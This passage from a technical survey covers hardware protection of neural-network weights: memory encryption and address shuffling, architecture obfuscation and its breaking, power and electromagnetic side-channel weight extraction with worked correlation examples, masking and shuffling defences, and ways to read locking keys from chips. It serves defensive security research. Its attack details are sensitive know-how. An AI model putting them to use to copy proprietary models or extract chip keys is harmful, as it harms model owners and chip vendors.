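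Zuo and colleagues' design, SEAL, stores each counter next to its data, so one memory access fetches both. It also encrypts only some of the weights. In most layers, SEAL adds up the absolute values of the weights that act on each input channel and encrypts the groups with the largest sums. It fully encrypts the first two convolutional layers and the last layers.

Encrypting only the weights would not protect them from an attacker who can read the inputs and outputs. If an input of 2 produces an output of 6, the weight must be 3, and with enough inputs and outputs the attacker can solve for a whole matrix. SEAL therefore also encrypts every input channel that is multiplied by an encrypted weight. In simulations with three image classifiers, SEAL reduced instructions per cycle by only 5 to 7 percent.

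To choose how much to encrypt, the team simulated a thief who kept the unencrypted weights and retrained the rest, using 5,000 images and another 40,000 generated from them, all labelled by the victim's accelerator. They looked for an amount of encryption at which this thief did no better than one who had seen no weights. This test is reasonable for a model trained from scratch, but if the owner had fine-tuned a public model, the thief could probably identify that model from the unencrypted weights and fill in the rest from the public copy instead of from random numbers.

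Tessera, Naskar's design, encrypts all the weights and needs no stored counters. Weights don't change while a model runs, so the pad can depend on just the key, a number unique to the model, and the address. The decryption engine sits between the DRAM and the accelerator and passes decrypted weights only into the accelerator's internal memory.

The pad has to depend on the memory address. If two blocks shared a pad, an attacker could XOR their encrypted contents to cancel it out. Many networks contain long runs of zeros, and XORing a block with zeros leaves it unchanged, so the result would often be the actual weights.

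Naskar measured how long it takes to produce a pad and how long it takes to fetch data from memory on three computers.

| Computer | Time to make the pad | Time to fetch the data | Speed if decryption waits for the data | Projected speed with Tessera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel i9-12900H | 4.2 ns | 71.6 ns | 94.4% | 98.5% |
| Jetson AGX Xavier | 16.8 ns | 43.2 ns | 72.0% | 98.5% |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 12.1 ns | 38.7 ns | 76.2% | 98.5% |

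The speeds are percentages of the unencrypted maximum. Tessera also works on 64 bytes at a time, the smallest amount the memory delivers. Naskar compares this with encryption in pages of 4,096 bytes, where fetching a 128-byte piece of a layer moves 32 times as much data as the accelerator needs.

Nobody has built a Tessera chip, and the projected speeds come from a simple formula that ignores competition for the memory. The engine's estimated size, 0.04 square millimetres for 22.4 gigabytes per second, also looks optimistic. The published AES engines that Zuo and colleagues list take up 1.1 to 6.6 square millimetres and handle 6.6 to 19 gigabytes per second. Older manufacturing processes may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

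Naskar's formula gives only one counter value for each 64-byte block, but AES produces 16 bytes at a time, so a real chip would have to number the four quarters of the block separately to avoid repeating the same pad within it. Tessera also protects only weights. If the results passing between layers went through shared memory unencrypted, an attacker could use them to solve for the weights, as Zuo and colleagues warn. Those results change constantly, so encrypting them safely would require the counters that Tessera avoids.

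### Changing weights without reading them

Tessera keeps the weights confidential but doesn't check that they are genuine. In counter mode, flipping one bit of the encrypted data flips the same bit of the decrypted data. An attacker who can write to memory could therefore reverse the sign of a weight without knowing its value, and the chip would keep running normally. Naskar calls this a security-critical gap and the most urgent one to close before anyone uses the design, because a few flipped bits can lower a network's accuracy or make it misclassify particular inputs.

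The gap may also leak information about the weights. Reversing the sign of a weight *w* changes its neuron's total by 2*wx*, where *x* is the input. Someone who compares the network's outputs before and after the change could learn something about *w*.

The standard remedy is a tag, a short code that the chip computes from the data with a secret key and checks each time it reads the data back. Naskar suggests a tag for every 64-byte block, protected by a tree of further codes whose root stays on the chip. Fetching these codes takes bandwidth. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* reports that a scheme modelled on SGX, Intel's protected-memory technology, increased memory traffic by about 30 percent in tests.

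That paper's own design computes one tag per layer. These tags are few enough to keep on the chip, so they add almost no traffic. *SeDA* (2025) does much the same, with tags for layers or entire models. But the chip can't detect a change until it has read the whole layer, so it would have to hold back its answer until the check was complete.

### Shuffling a model inside GPU memory

In a data centre, a graphics processor (GPU) usually loads a language model once, over the PCIe link from the host computer, and keeps it in its own memory for as long as the service runs. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CLOAKLM*, point out that Nvidia's confidential computing mode encrypts the link and restricts access to this memory but leaves the contents unencrypted. They say that the mode adds roughly 10 to 20 percent in delay and that most services don't use it.

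Their alternative, CloakLM, is software that disguises where the weights are. Serving software normally puts a model's layers into continuous stretches of memory, in order, so a thief with a raw copy of the memory can find the layer boundaries. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters the model across the GPU's physical memory in two-megabyte pages. The GPU's address tables record where the pages are, so the serving software can address the model as usual. CloakLM also fills the PCIe link with meaningless traffic to slow anyone copying data over it.

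CloakLM reduced the share of Llama 3.1 8B's address ranges that were continuous in physical memory from 91 percent to 2.4 percent. Jain and colleagues then simulated a thief who has a memory dump, knows the architecture, and has one correct input and output to check against. They tried different orders of the continuous segments and reconstructed up to 11 gigabytes of an unprotected model in about eight hours, but couldn't reconstruct even 64 megabytes in that time with CloakLM.

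They also simulated a tap on the PCIe link. They recovered a small two-class image classifier exactly from the default traffic. When CloakLM shuffled the layers, the recovered copy's accuracy fell from about 90 percent to about 50 percent, no better than guessing.

The overhead is small. Shuffling the pages takes about 1.5 seconds per GPU and has no measurable effect on the speed of each step afterwards. The extra PCIe traffic adds about 1.1 seconds of loading time per gigabyte. It raises the time to steal 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to just over eight minutes, which is unlikely to deter an attacker who has got that far.

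The memory-dump test is not very demanding, because the simulated thief tries different page orders without looking at what the pages contain. Each page is readable and holds about a million 16-bit weights in their proper sequence, so a better attack would use the contents to decide which pages belong together. If the model was fine-tuned from a public one, the thief could match every page to the most similar part of the public model, much as Wang and colleagues matched disguised columns. Jain and colleagues aim to make reconstruction more expensive than training an equivalent model, rather than impossible, but an eight-hour experiment can't show that they have done so.

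### Disguising the layers

CloakLM doesn't try to hide the model's architecture. Oblivious RAM is the most thorough way to hide it from someone watching the bus, since it disguises the pattern of memory accesses as well as the data. *NeuroUnlock* (Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues, 2022) cites a tenfold increase in delay from oblivious RAM, which rules it out for most accelerators.

Methods with less overhead disguise only part of the memory access pattern. Liu proposed combining shuffled data, randomised addresses and dummy memory accesses. Random noise alone gives little protection. The error rate of DeepSniffer, an attack that uses machine learning to deduce layers from GPU activity, rose only from 0.08 on clean measurements to 0.16 with 5 to 30 percent added noise.

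*NeurObfuscator* (Li, He and colleagues, 2021) instead uses software to rewrite the network so that it gives the same answers but leaves a different trace. The software can split one layer into several smaller ones, insert a layer that passes its input through unchanged, or add a layer whose weights are all zero. It can also duplicate channels or alter tile sizes to disguise a layer's dimensions. A genetic algorithm searches for the combination that most confuses a simulated attacker while keeping the added delay within a set limit.

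They measured success by the attacker's layer error rate:

layer error rate = (insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the guess into the true list of layers) / (true number of layers)

If the true network has four layers and the guess has one layer too many and one of the wrong type, the rate is 2/4, or 0.5. It can exceed 1 if the guess is much too long. On ResNet-18, NeurObfuscator achieved a rate of 2.44, or 44 corrections, with 2 percent more delay. In a separate test, also with 2 percent more delay, the attacker mistook a layer with 64 input and 128 output channels for one with 207 input and 93 output channels.

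The simulated attacker had been trained only on ordinary networks, but Ahmadi and colleagues trained one on disguised networks. They generated random networks, ran them through NeurObfuscator, and used a conventional attack to infer the layers from the GPU's activity. They then trained a model of the kind used for language translation to convert the disguised list of layers back into the original.

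On 200 new random networks, this attack, NeuroUnlock, reduced the average error rate from 0.62 to 0.2. On four standard image classifiers, the rate fell from 0.64 to 0.31. The team rebuilt VGG-11, one of those classifiers, from the recovered layers and used the copy to design images meant to fool the original. These succeeded 75 percent of the time, compared with 0.3 percent for images designed with the disguised architecture. NeurObfuscator was slower in these tests than in its developers' own, increasing the delay by an average of 37 percent.

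NeuroUnlock succeeds because the genetic algorithm tends to make similar choices for similar networks. Ahmadi and colleagues' own defence, ReDLock, picks its changes at random. It kept NeuroUnlock's error rate at 0.64 on the standard networks, but doubled their running time. That rate is still below the team's own standard for a safe defence, which is an error close to 1 or above. Images designed with the help of the partly recovered network still fooled the original 40 percent of the time.

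### Fixed-size bins

Rewriting the network doesn't stop HuffDuff, because zeros added as a disguise disappear when the chip compresses the data. Shrivastava and Sarangi's design, SparseLock, uses compression as part of the defence. The accelerator compresses each tile, encrypts it, and packs it with others into a fixed-size bin (60 kilobytes in their tests). It always reads and writes whole bins and pads any that aren't full, so someone watching the bus can't see where one tile ends and the next begins. A small encrypted table records which tiles are in each bin.

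Compression also more than offsets the slowdown from hiding the traffic. In simulations of VGG-16 and ResNet-18, SparseLock ran 1.7 times as fast as an accelerator with neither compression nor protection. Compression alone made it 2.5 times as fast, so hiding the traffic cut the speed by about a third. SparseLock was also faster than DNNCloak, a 2022 defence that relies partly on dummy accesses.

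HuffDuff failed when Shrivastava and Sarangi tried it on SparseLock. They estimate that the attacker is again left with about 10⁹⁸ possible architectures for VGG-16. They argue that SparseLock is secure partly because working out the contents of packed bins is a mathematically hard problem. But an attacker may not need the exact contents, since the number of bins still gives a rough idea of how much data each layer uses. In their measurements on uncompressed networks, the correlation between memory traffic and the hidden layer parameters was 0.57, compared with 0.92 for DNNCloak. The lower correlation is a clear improvement, but it still leaves information an attacker could learn from. They didn't test an attack trained on SparseLock's own traffic, as NeuroUnlock was on NeurObfuscator's.

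Hiding the layers matters less for large language models, because most of them stack nearly identical blocks in a design that is already public. It is more useful for the specialised networks in cameras and other small devices. Tessera, which is meant for such devices, leaves hiding the layers to future work, and Naskar acknowledges that the timing and volume of its traffic could reveal their shapes. Even if the traffic were concealed, the chip's electromagnetic emissions would still show how long each operation takes.

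## Power and electromagnetic leakage, and masking

A chip uses a little power each time a bit inside it changes, and the changing currents produce a faint electromagnetic field. Camouflage, locking and memory encryption don't stop this. A camouflaged gate switches like an ordinary gate with the same function. A locked chip computes the correct values once it has the right key, and an accelerator that reads encrypted weights has to decrypt them before it multiplies. Someone who has the device and knows its inputs can therefore measure its power use or electromagnetic field and infer the weights.

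### Finding one weight

The standard method, correlation power analysis, comes from attacks on cipher keys. Against a neural network, it usually targets the register that holds a neuron's running total. At each step, the chip computes

new total = old total + *w* × *x*

where *w* is the secret weight and *x* is an input the attacker knows. The power that the register uses depends roughly on how many of its bits change, a number called the Hamming distance between the old total and the new one. The attacker guesses *w*, predicts the number of changed bits for many different inputs, and checks how well the predictions match the measurements.

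Suppose the old total is 3 (0011 in binary) and the weight is 1, 2 or 3. If the weight is 3 and the input is 1, the new total is 6 (0110), so two bits change. The attacker predicts how many bits change for each possible weight with each of four inputs.

| Input | Measured power | Changed bits if *w* = 1 | Changed bits if *w* = 2 | Changed bits if *w* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
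| 2 | 4.9 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Correlation** | | **0.05** | **0.66** | **0.99** |

The last row gives the correlation between predictions *h* and measurements *p*:

*r* = Σ(*h*ᵢ − *h̄*)(*p*ᵢ − *p̄*) / √(Σ(*h*ᵢ − *h̄*)² × Σ(*p*ᵢ − *p̄*)²)

Here, *h̄* and *p̄* are averages. The result is 1 if *h* and *p* rise and fall exactly together and close to 0 if they are unrelated, so the weight is almost certainly 3. The attacker can now calculate the new total and go on to the next weight. After recovering a whole layer, the attacker calculates its outputs and starts on the next layer.

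The first weight is harder to find because the old total is zero, so the number of changed bits is the number of 1s in the product. Weights of 1 and 2 then look identical, since doubling a binary number only shifts its digits one place. Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, attacked a single multiply-accumulate unit with 8-bit weights on an FPGA. They couldn't isolate the first weight, so they guessed the first two together, which meant testing 65,536 combinations. They succeeded with about 20,000 traces, each a recording of the chip's power use or emissions during one run.

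The same method could also target a model lock's key, with fewer possibilities to test. For a first-layer neuron in HPNN, the attacker would compare only two predictions, one with the sign flipped and one without. Negating an integer usually changes many of its bits, which should make the difference easy to see. In LLA, the attacker would have to find which of 16 positions each value moves to, but could calculate the values themselves from the published weights. Li and colleagues ran their attacks on both locks in software, so their tests don't show how much of the key a real chip would leak.

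### Units that work in parallel

The power measured for a whole chip is the sum of what all its circuits draw. Brosch and colleagues tested how many multiply-accumulate units could run at once before the attack failed. All the units received the same input but held different weights. In simulations without noise, wrong guesses began to match better than the right one at about 15 units. On the FPGA, this happened at eight units, even with 100,000 traces and a clock slowed to 1 MHz to separate the signals from consecutive steps.

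Measuring total power is very unlikely to make this attack work against a large systolic array, which has thousands of units. An attacker can instead hold a small electromagnetic probe close to the silicon, where it mainly picks up the nearest circuits. Brosch and colleagues estimate that the probe would need to isolate the emissions of four or fewer units on their FPGA.

To make accurate predictions, the attacker also needs to know how many units run in parallel and how many bits each number has. Lomet, Salvador and colleagues (2025), in *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters*, recovered both from an FPGA running a five-layer digit classifier. Their sensor was a small circuit on the same FPGA, which an attacker might be able to install if several customers share the chip. They recorded 800 traces from each of eight versions of the accelerator and trained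 software to identify the version from its traces. The software was right more than 95 percent of the time with one new trace, and almost always with four traces averaged together. Each attack took less than a second. However, the attacker had to know the network and the design software already, and had only eight versions to choose from.

### Attacks on graphics processors

BarraCUDA, published in 2025, was an electromagnetic attack on Nvidia's Jetson embedded computers. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* reports that it recovered the weights of convolutional layers with high accuracy. It needed millions of traces.

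Some of the same researchers then found a more efficient attack. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) targeted Tensor Cores, the specialised matrix-multiplication units in newer Nvidia processors, using a probe placed over the exposed silicon of a Jetson Orin Nano. In this processor, 16 running totals use the same weight at the same moment, each with a different input. BarraCUDA modelled a single thread of the computation, whereas *Kraken* added up the predicted changes in all 16 totals.

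The attack recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. The paper gives the average number of traces as 100,000 in one place and 300,000 in another. The same weight comes up at several moments in each trace, and combining three of these moments reduced the number of traces needed for one weight to just over 10,000. The attack relied on chosen inputs. Each result depended on four weights, so the team isolated one weight by setting the inputs for the other three to zero.

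Horvath and colleagues also tested a desktop graphics card, an RTX 4090 running the language model Llama 3.2 1B, with an antenna a metre away behind glass. They assumed that the attacker knew seven weights and was trying to find the eighth, which had 5,106 possible values. After two million traces, the correct value ranked first in one weight matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in a third. Some information about the weights evidently travels that far, but not nearly enough was recovered to steal a model. Metal shielding would also block the signal.

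The chosen-input trick doesn't work on language models, because every token has a fixed list of features and the attacker can't set most of them to zero. However, many companies customise a public model with low-rank adapters, and Horvath and colleagues point out that a thief would then need only the adapters.

### Copying a whole network

In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (November 2026), Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues asked how many traces it would take to copy every layer of a trained network. They simulated an attacker who can measure exactly how many bits change at every step. This attacker needs fewer than ten traces to recover a full AES key, but needed far more to copy a neural network, even when the copy only had to match the original's accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs.

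| Network | Layers | Weights | Noise-free traces for an equally accurate copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | More than 200,000 |

Depth affects the difficulty of the attack much more than size does, since VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights. In VGG-11, the second layer took about 500 traces, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. The attempt on ResNet-18 used about 2,400 hours of GPU time, worth more than $5,000, and failed in the second-to-last layer.

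Exact copies were harder still. Even 150,000 traces left some of the small network's weights wrong. Qaiss and colleagues give two main reasons.

The first is rounding. The simulated networks used half-precision numbers, which keep about three decimal digits. Suppose the input is 2 and the weight is either 0.31 or 0.32, so the product is 0.62 or 0.64. If the old total is 1.2, the new total is 1.82 or 1.84, which the attacker may be able to tell apart. If the old total is 51.2, the new total is 51.82 or 51.84, and both round to 51.8. The register then holds the same number for both weights, so no measurement can distinguish them with that input. Totals tend to grow as a neuron adds more products. In the small network, neighbouring weight values gave the same total for about half of the inputs at the second step of a sum, and for nearly all of them late in the longest sums.

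The other reason is that data varies less in deeper layers. A classifier gradually discards the differences between one cat and another, and ReLU turns many values into zero. If an input to a deep layer takes only a few different values across thousands of images, the attacker has little to compare. Real photographs worked better than random pixels in nearly every layer. Because a convolutional layer applies each filter at many positions in the image, the attacker could also pick the position where the data varied most. Without this choice, the attack on VGG-11 failed even with 40,000 traces.

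Tests on untrained networks can be misleading. BarraCUDA's target had random weights between −5 and 5. When Qaiss and colleagues gave their small network weights like these, the values it computed were too large for the number format from the fourth layer onwards, and the attack soon got every weight wrong.

### Why approximate copies are easier

Rounding hides small errors from the attacker, but it also reduces their effect on the rest of the network. If two weights give the same rounded total for almost every input, the attacker can use either one with hardly any difference. Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight by the smallest possible amount and found that, within a few steps, more than 80 percent of the later totals were the same as before. ReLU removes other errors, because a total that is slightly wrong but still negative becomes zero. The attacker can't find the weight for an input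 that is always zero, but doesn't need it.

An imperfect copy of a neural network can still be useful to an attacker, whereas a cipher key must be recovered exactly. The copy of the small network made from 5,000 traces was as accurate as the original and almost as useful for designing images to fool the original.

Sometimes the attack gets the sign of every weight in a neuron wrong. If the inputs are never negative, reversing all the weights' signs changes only the sign bit of each total, and the number of bits that change from one total to the next stays the same. In the last layer, this error makes the copy fail on one class of image. The thief can find the error with a few labelled examples and reverse the signs again.

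A partial copy is useful too. Qaiss and colleagues kept the early layers they had recovered, trained the rest from scratch, and needed much less training data to match the original's accuracy.

### What noise does

Real measurements contain noise. A small amount of noise raised the number of traces needed for the eight-layer network from 5,000 to about 200,000. Doubling the noise raised the number to about 400,000, and after another doubling, 800,000 traces weren't enough.

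The noise on a real device was far higher than any of these levels. To estimate it, Qaiss and colleagues simulated BarraCUDA's setting, with a random network, 12.24 million traces, and an attacker who already knew all the earlier weights. They increased the noise until their results roughly matched BarraCUDA's, with 86 percent of the first layer's weights right and 76 percent of the second's. They then switched to a trained network and made the attacker rely on their own earlier guesses. With the same noise and number of traces, the attacker got only 33.9 percent of the first layer's weights and 1.7 percent of the second's exactly right.

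An attack can need far fewer than ten million traces. Horvath and colleagues recovered a complete first layer from a real chip with a few hundred thousand at most. They had the advantages of 8-bit integer weights, chosen inputs and a better model of the processor. Qaiss and colleagues acknowledge that integers may be easier to attack, and many small accelerators use them. But neither team copied a full network from a real device, and both describe doing so as an open problem. Horvath, Batina and Yarom worked on both papers, so the doubts come partly from people who build these attacks.

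For now, the most exposed models are probably small ones with integer weights, running on slow chips that do little in parallel. To copy a large language model this way, an attacker would have to recover far more layers than ResNet-18 has, despite noise and parallel hardware.

### Masking

Masking splits each secret value into random shares, so no single register holds a predictable value. Suppose a weight is 5 and the chip does arithmetic on bytes, which wrap around to 0 after 255. The chip picks a random number, say 200, as the first share. The second share must be 61, because 200 + 61 = 261, which wraps around to 5.

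To multiply the weight by an input of 3, the chip multiplies each share separately. On the next run it picks a new random number.

| | First share | Second share | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First run:** weight | 200 | 61 | 5 |
| Weight × 3 | 88 | 183 | 15 |
| **Second run:** weight | 30 | 231 | 5 |
| Weight × 3 | 90 | 181 | 15 |

Both runs give the right answer, but the registers hold different numbers each time. Each share is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 255, so an attacker who predicts bit changes from a weight of 5 finds no correlation. The chip must not add the shares together until the end, because their sum would leak.

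Shares are easy to add and to multiply by a known input, but ReLU is not easy to compute on them, because it depends on whether the total is positive and neither share alone reveals that. For example, the shares 88 and 183 represent 15, while 88 and 153 represent 241, which is how a byte stores −15. The chip therefore needs a special circuit that works out the sign without combining the shares. This kind of masking also relies on whole numbers that wrap around exactly, so it doesn't suit half-precision arithmetic.

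The amount of computation rises quickly with the number of shares. After the first layer, the inputs are in shares as well, and multiplying two shared values means multiplying every share of one by every share of the other, which takes four multiplications with two shares and nine with three. *Double Strike* (Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues, 2026) describes masking's overhead as quadratic.

An attacker can respond by combining measurements of all the shares, which cryptographers call a higher-order attack. This usually takes many more traces, because combining the measurements also combines their noise. Adding shares makes the attack harder but also makes the chip larger or slower.

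### Shuffling

Shuffling changes when the chip processes values, but not the values themselves. If a processor computes ten neurons one after another in a new random order each time, the attacker's target neuron appears at any given moment in only about one trace in ten. This cuts the correlation *r* to roughly a tenth. Because the number of traces needed rises roughly with 1/*r*², the attacker needs about a hundred times as many as without shuffling. A better attack adds up the power from all ten moments, so the sum always includes the target neuron along with the nine others. It needs only about ten times as many traces as without shuffling.

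Shuffling the products within a neuron also makes the attack harder, because the running total then depends on which products came first. The chip needs random numbers and some control logic but no extra multiplications, so shuffling usually adds much less overhead than masking. However, *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) points out that shuffling relies on the chip doing operations one at a time. A TPU or graphics processor does many at once, which leaves fewer possible orders.

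### Protecting a chip that is already on sale

Masking an accelerator usually requires new hardware, so it can't protect devices that people already own. Kurian and colleagues developed a defence for Google's Edge TPU that only requires different training. The model's owner trains several versions of each layer, and the chip randomly picks one version of each layer for every run. Training uses random combinations of versions so that any combination gives good answers. A second training goal makes the versions' weights differ more from each other.

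The Edge TPU can't run "if" instructions, so it can't skip the unused versions. For fully connected layers, it multiplies the chosen version's weights by 1 and the others' by 0, then adds them up. For convolutional layers, it computes every version in random order and keeps one result. This makes the network considerably slower.

| Network | Versions per protected layer | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Running time | Model size |
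|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 2 | +0.6 | 3.4× | 2.3× |
| Digit classifier | 8 | −0.5 | 5.1× | 4.3× |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 2 | −0.5 | 2.6× | 2.1× |
| EfficientNet, first two layers only | 3 | −0.3 | 3.2× | 1.04× |

Kurian and colleagues assessed the leakage with a standard test that compares traces from one fixed input with traces from random inputs:

*t* = (difference between the two averages) / √(*σ*₁²/*N*₁ + *σ*₂²/*N*₂)

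*σ*² is the variance of each group of traces and *N* is the number of traces in it. A score above 4.5 counts as detectable leakage. With two versions and 100,000 traces, the digit classifier's highest score fell from 312 to 101 in the second layer, but only from 155 to 152 in the first. The team attributes the first layer's score to leakage from the inputs, which this defence doesn't hide.

With eight versions and a much stronger push to keep them different, most of the second layer scored below 4.5, and the first layer's highest score was 42. But this test used only 20,000 traces, and the score grows with the square root of the number of traces. With 100,000 traces, the 42 would become about 94, and more of the second layer would probably exceed 4.5.

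A weakness of the defence is that its trained versions never change, whereas masking uses fresh random numbers on every run. Any combination of versions works, so a thief needs only one version of each layer. With two versions, a correct guess for one of them would still match the measurements in about half of the runs, so the attacker would probably need several times as many traces but not a new method.

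### Skipping pixels at random

MACPruning, which Ding and colleagues presented in 2025, was meant to protect the network with little overhead by skipping some of its computation. The owner marks the pixels that matter most to the network's accuracy. In the first layer, the chip always processes these pixels and randomly skips some of the others. This changes the timing and the running totals from one run to the next, so the attacker can't easily line up the traces or predict the totals.

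Casalino and colleagues broke this defence in January 2026. The original code wasn't public, so they wrote their own version and ran it on a small ARM Cortex-M4 processor. The program checks whether each pixel is important and, if not, whether to skip it. Each of the three possible outcomes takes different steps and leaves a recognisable pattern in the power trace. The team labelled every operation by its pattern, then cut out the parts for the important pixels and joined them together. The new traces lined up, so ordinary correlation analysis worked again.

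They used 50,000 traces to target 35 weights, 25 of which belonged to important pixels, in a network with five neurons in its first layer. As in some of the other tests, they assumed the attacker already knew the earlier weights.

| Attack | Important weights recovered |
|---|---|
| Standard correlation analysis on the protected network | 3 of 25 |
| Correlation analysis after sorting the traces | 24 of 25 |

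Without any protection, the standard attack recovered 34 of the 35 weights, so MACPruning added almost no protection. The new attack also recovered the ten less important weights, because on this processor a weight can still affect power use during the next operation, which in each case involved an important pixel.

Rewriting the program to treat important and unimportant pixels alike wouldn't fix the problem, because the attacker could still see which pixels the chip skipped, and the chip never skips an important one. If the chip skips each unimportant pixel half the time, the chance that it processes a particular unimportant pixel in all 20 of 20 runs is about one in a million. The attacker would soon know which pixels were important and could sort the traces as before.

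## Keeping the key on the chip secret

Locks, scrambled memory arrays and bus encryption all depend on an attacker not being able to get the key out of a working chip. An attacker can work out the key from power measurements, or read it where the chip stores it or from the wires that carry it to the lock.

### Where the key has to appear

The design house can send the key to the chip in encrypted form. In EPIC, the original logic-locking proposal, each chip generates its own public and private keys when it first powers up and burns them into fuses. The design house encrypts the locking key with the chip's public key, and only that chip's private key can decrypt it. Another method, which needs less circuitry, combines the key with the chip's PUF response, much as RBNN does for model keys.

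The disguise has to end before the lock, because XOR gates and switches work only with the true key bits.

| Stage | What the chip holds | Is the true key readable? |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | The key, encrypted or combined with a PUF response | No |
| Storage | The key, or another secret that unlocks it, in fuses or protected memory | Often, and otherwise the other secret may give it away |
| Unlocking circuit | The result of the decryption or XOR | Yes |
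| Registers and wires that feed the lock | The true key | Yes, while the lock is working |

*A critical view on the real-world security of logic locking* (Engels, Hoffmann and Paar, 2022) argues that the last row undermines the whole technique. A chip that encrypts data can fetch its key from protected memory when needed and clear it straight afterwards. But a locked circuit malfunctions without its key, so its registers must hold the key for as long as the chip runs. Protecting the memory therefore achieves little, and the attacker doesn't have to time the attack to a particular moment.

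Some locks on neural networks don't need the whole key all the time. LLA needs its key during only one matrix multiplication per token, and HPNN's key bits change as the hardware moves from neuron to neuron. A designer could use this to keep most of the key out of the registers most of the time. But the chip repeats the same steps for every token or image, so an attacker who missed part of the key could run them again.

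### Reading the stored bits

Many chips store keys in antifuses, tiny insulators that become permanently conductive when the manufacturer applies a high voltage. In *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*, Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025) used a focused ion beam, a standard tool in laboratories that investigate faulty chips, to read bits from a widely used antifuse design. Their result contradicts suppliers' long-standing claim that antifuses are much harder to read than other kinds of memory.

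Researchers at the security company IOActive targeted the RP2350, a small Raspberry Pi microcontroller with an off-the-shelf antifuse memory from Synopsys. IOActive (2025) estimates that someone with the chip, an ion beam and equipment for stripping chips could recover the memory's contents within days.

IOActive explains that the simple version of the attack reads two neighbouring rows together and gives a 1 if either bit is 1. A result of 0 therefore reveals both bits, but a result of 1 leaves three possibilities. If a random 128-bit key filled both rows, about 2⁷⁶ possible keys would remain on average, which is too many to try. If the key filled only one row and the other were blank, the attacker would get the whole key. A designer could fill the other row with the opposite of each key bit so that every result is 1, although a more refined attack might still separate the rows.

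Some attacks on stored secrets need no laboratory. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the root secret of AMD's EPYC Milan server processors using only software. The attacker must control the server's operating system and firmware. AMD had blocked software from reading the fuses that hold the secret, but had not properly blocked it from writing to them. Shen and Qin found two separate ways to exploit this mistake to recover the full secret.

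### Reading or changing the key in use

Optical probing reads signals inside a running chip by shining an infrared laser through the back of the silicon and measuring the reflected light. Engineers use it to find faults. *Defense-in-Depth* (2019) explains that it can reach the registers that hold a locking key, the key gates and the circuits that deliver the key. The attacker needs a laser scanning microscope, which advanced failure-analysis laboratories have.

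Rahman et al. demonstrated this in *The Key is Left under the Mat* (2020). They recovered key values from a 28 nm FPGA, according to Tan, Karri and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security*, who doubt that the method would work on the newest chips. Their main argument is the physical limit on how small a spot a lens can resolve:

*R* = 0.61 × *λ* / NA

*λ* is the laser's wavelength and NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. With a common 1,064 nm laser and an NA of 3, *R* is about 216 nm. On a 7 nm chip, a spot that size often covers a cluster of gates whose signals are very hard to separate. The attacker also has to find the key gates among millions of others, and the designer can make this harder by packing the key gates tightly among ordinary logic.

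Engels and colleagues think the key registers would be easier to find than that. A key register takes its inputs only from the key memory and loads only when the chip starts up, so software could pick it out of the netlist, which a foundry has. The limit on laser light also doesn't apply to the foundry's other instruments, such as electron beams and fine needles that touch the wires.

However, Engels and colleagues didn't carry out any of these attacks, and Rahman et al. used a fairly old type of chip in their demonstration, so their work doesn't establish that anyone can read a key from a leading AI chip. A large accelerator might also be awkward to probe because it has to stay cool while it runs, and the heat sink normally covers the side the laser has to reach. For a small edge accelerator made with an older process, an owner should assume that a well-equipped laboratory can read the key.

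An attacker may be able to learn the key by changing it instead of reading it. *ATPG-Guided Fault Injection Attacks on Logic Locking* (2020) proposes forcing every key bit but one to a known value and choosing an input that makes the remaining bit visible at the output. In the earlier two-bit example, the locked circuit computes

*y* = ((*x*₀ XOR *k*₀) AND *x*₁) XNOR *k*₁

If the attacker forces *k*₁ to 1 and enters 0 for *x*₀ and 1 for *x*₁, the output equals *k*₀. Recovering a 128-bit key takes about 128 such tests, even if the lock would withstand the SAT attack for billions of rounds. Forcing key bits is harder than working out the tests, since the attacker must precisely disturb many specific registers without affecting the rest of the chip.

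### Shields, sensors and keys that change

Chipmakers can make all of this harder. An active shield, a mesh of wires over the front of the chip, detects when someone cuts through it, but lasers come through the back. A sensor can detect someone polishing the back, but *Defense-in-Depth* points out that flip-chips, which manufacturers mount face down, don't need polishing. Most large processors are flip-chips. Tan and colleagues suggest making the chip from heavily doped silicon, which absorbs the lasers' infrared light.

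A protective coating can also serve as a physical unclonable function (PUF). Sensors under the coating measure random variations in its electrical properties, and the chip derives its key from them, so drilling through the coating changes the key. This protects a switched-off chip better than an alarm does, because an alarm needs power. But the coating doesn't hide the key once the chip has loaded it into the registers.

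Attackers have broken the protections on Raspberry Pi's RP2350 chip, even though it has sensors and other defences against fault injection, which means disturbing a chip until it makes a mistake the attacker can use. Raspberry Pi held a public contest to extract a secret from the chip. *Security through transparency*, the company's announcement of the results, reports that nobody won by the first deadline. After the company extended the contest and doubled the prize to $20,000, it received four valid entries, all of which required physical access to the chip. *Security through Transparency*, a research paper on the attacks, describes five ways to break the chip's protected start-up, using voltage changes, electromagnetic pulses and lasers.

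Another approach is to change keys so that a stolen one soon loses its value. AMD does this with the keys its server processors use to prove which firmware they are running. In simplified form, each firmware version *v* receives a secret *s*, and

*s*ᵥ₋₁ = Hash(*s*ᵥ)

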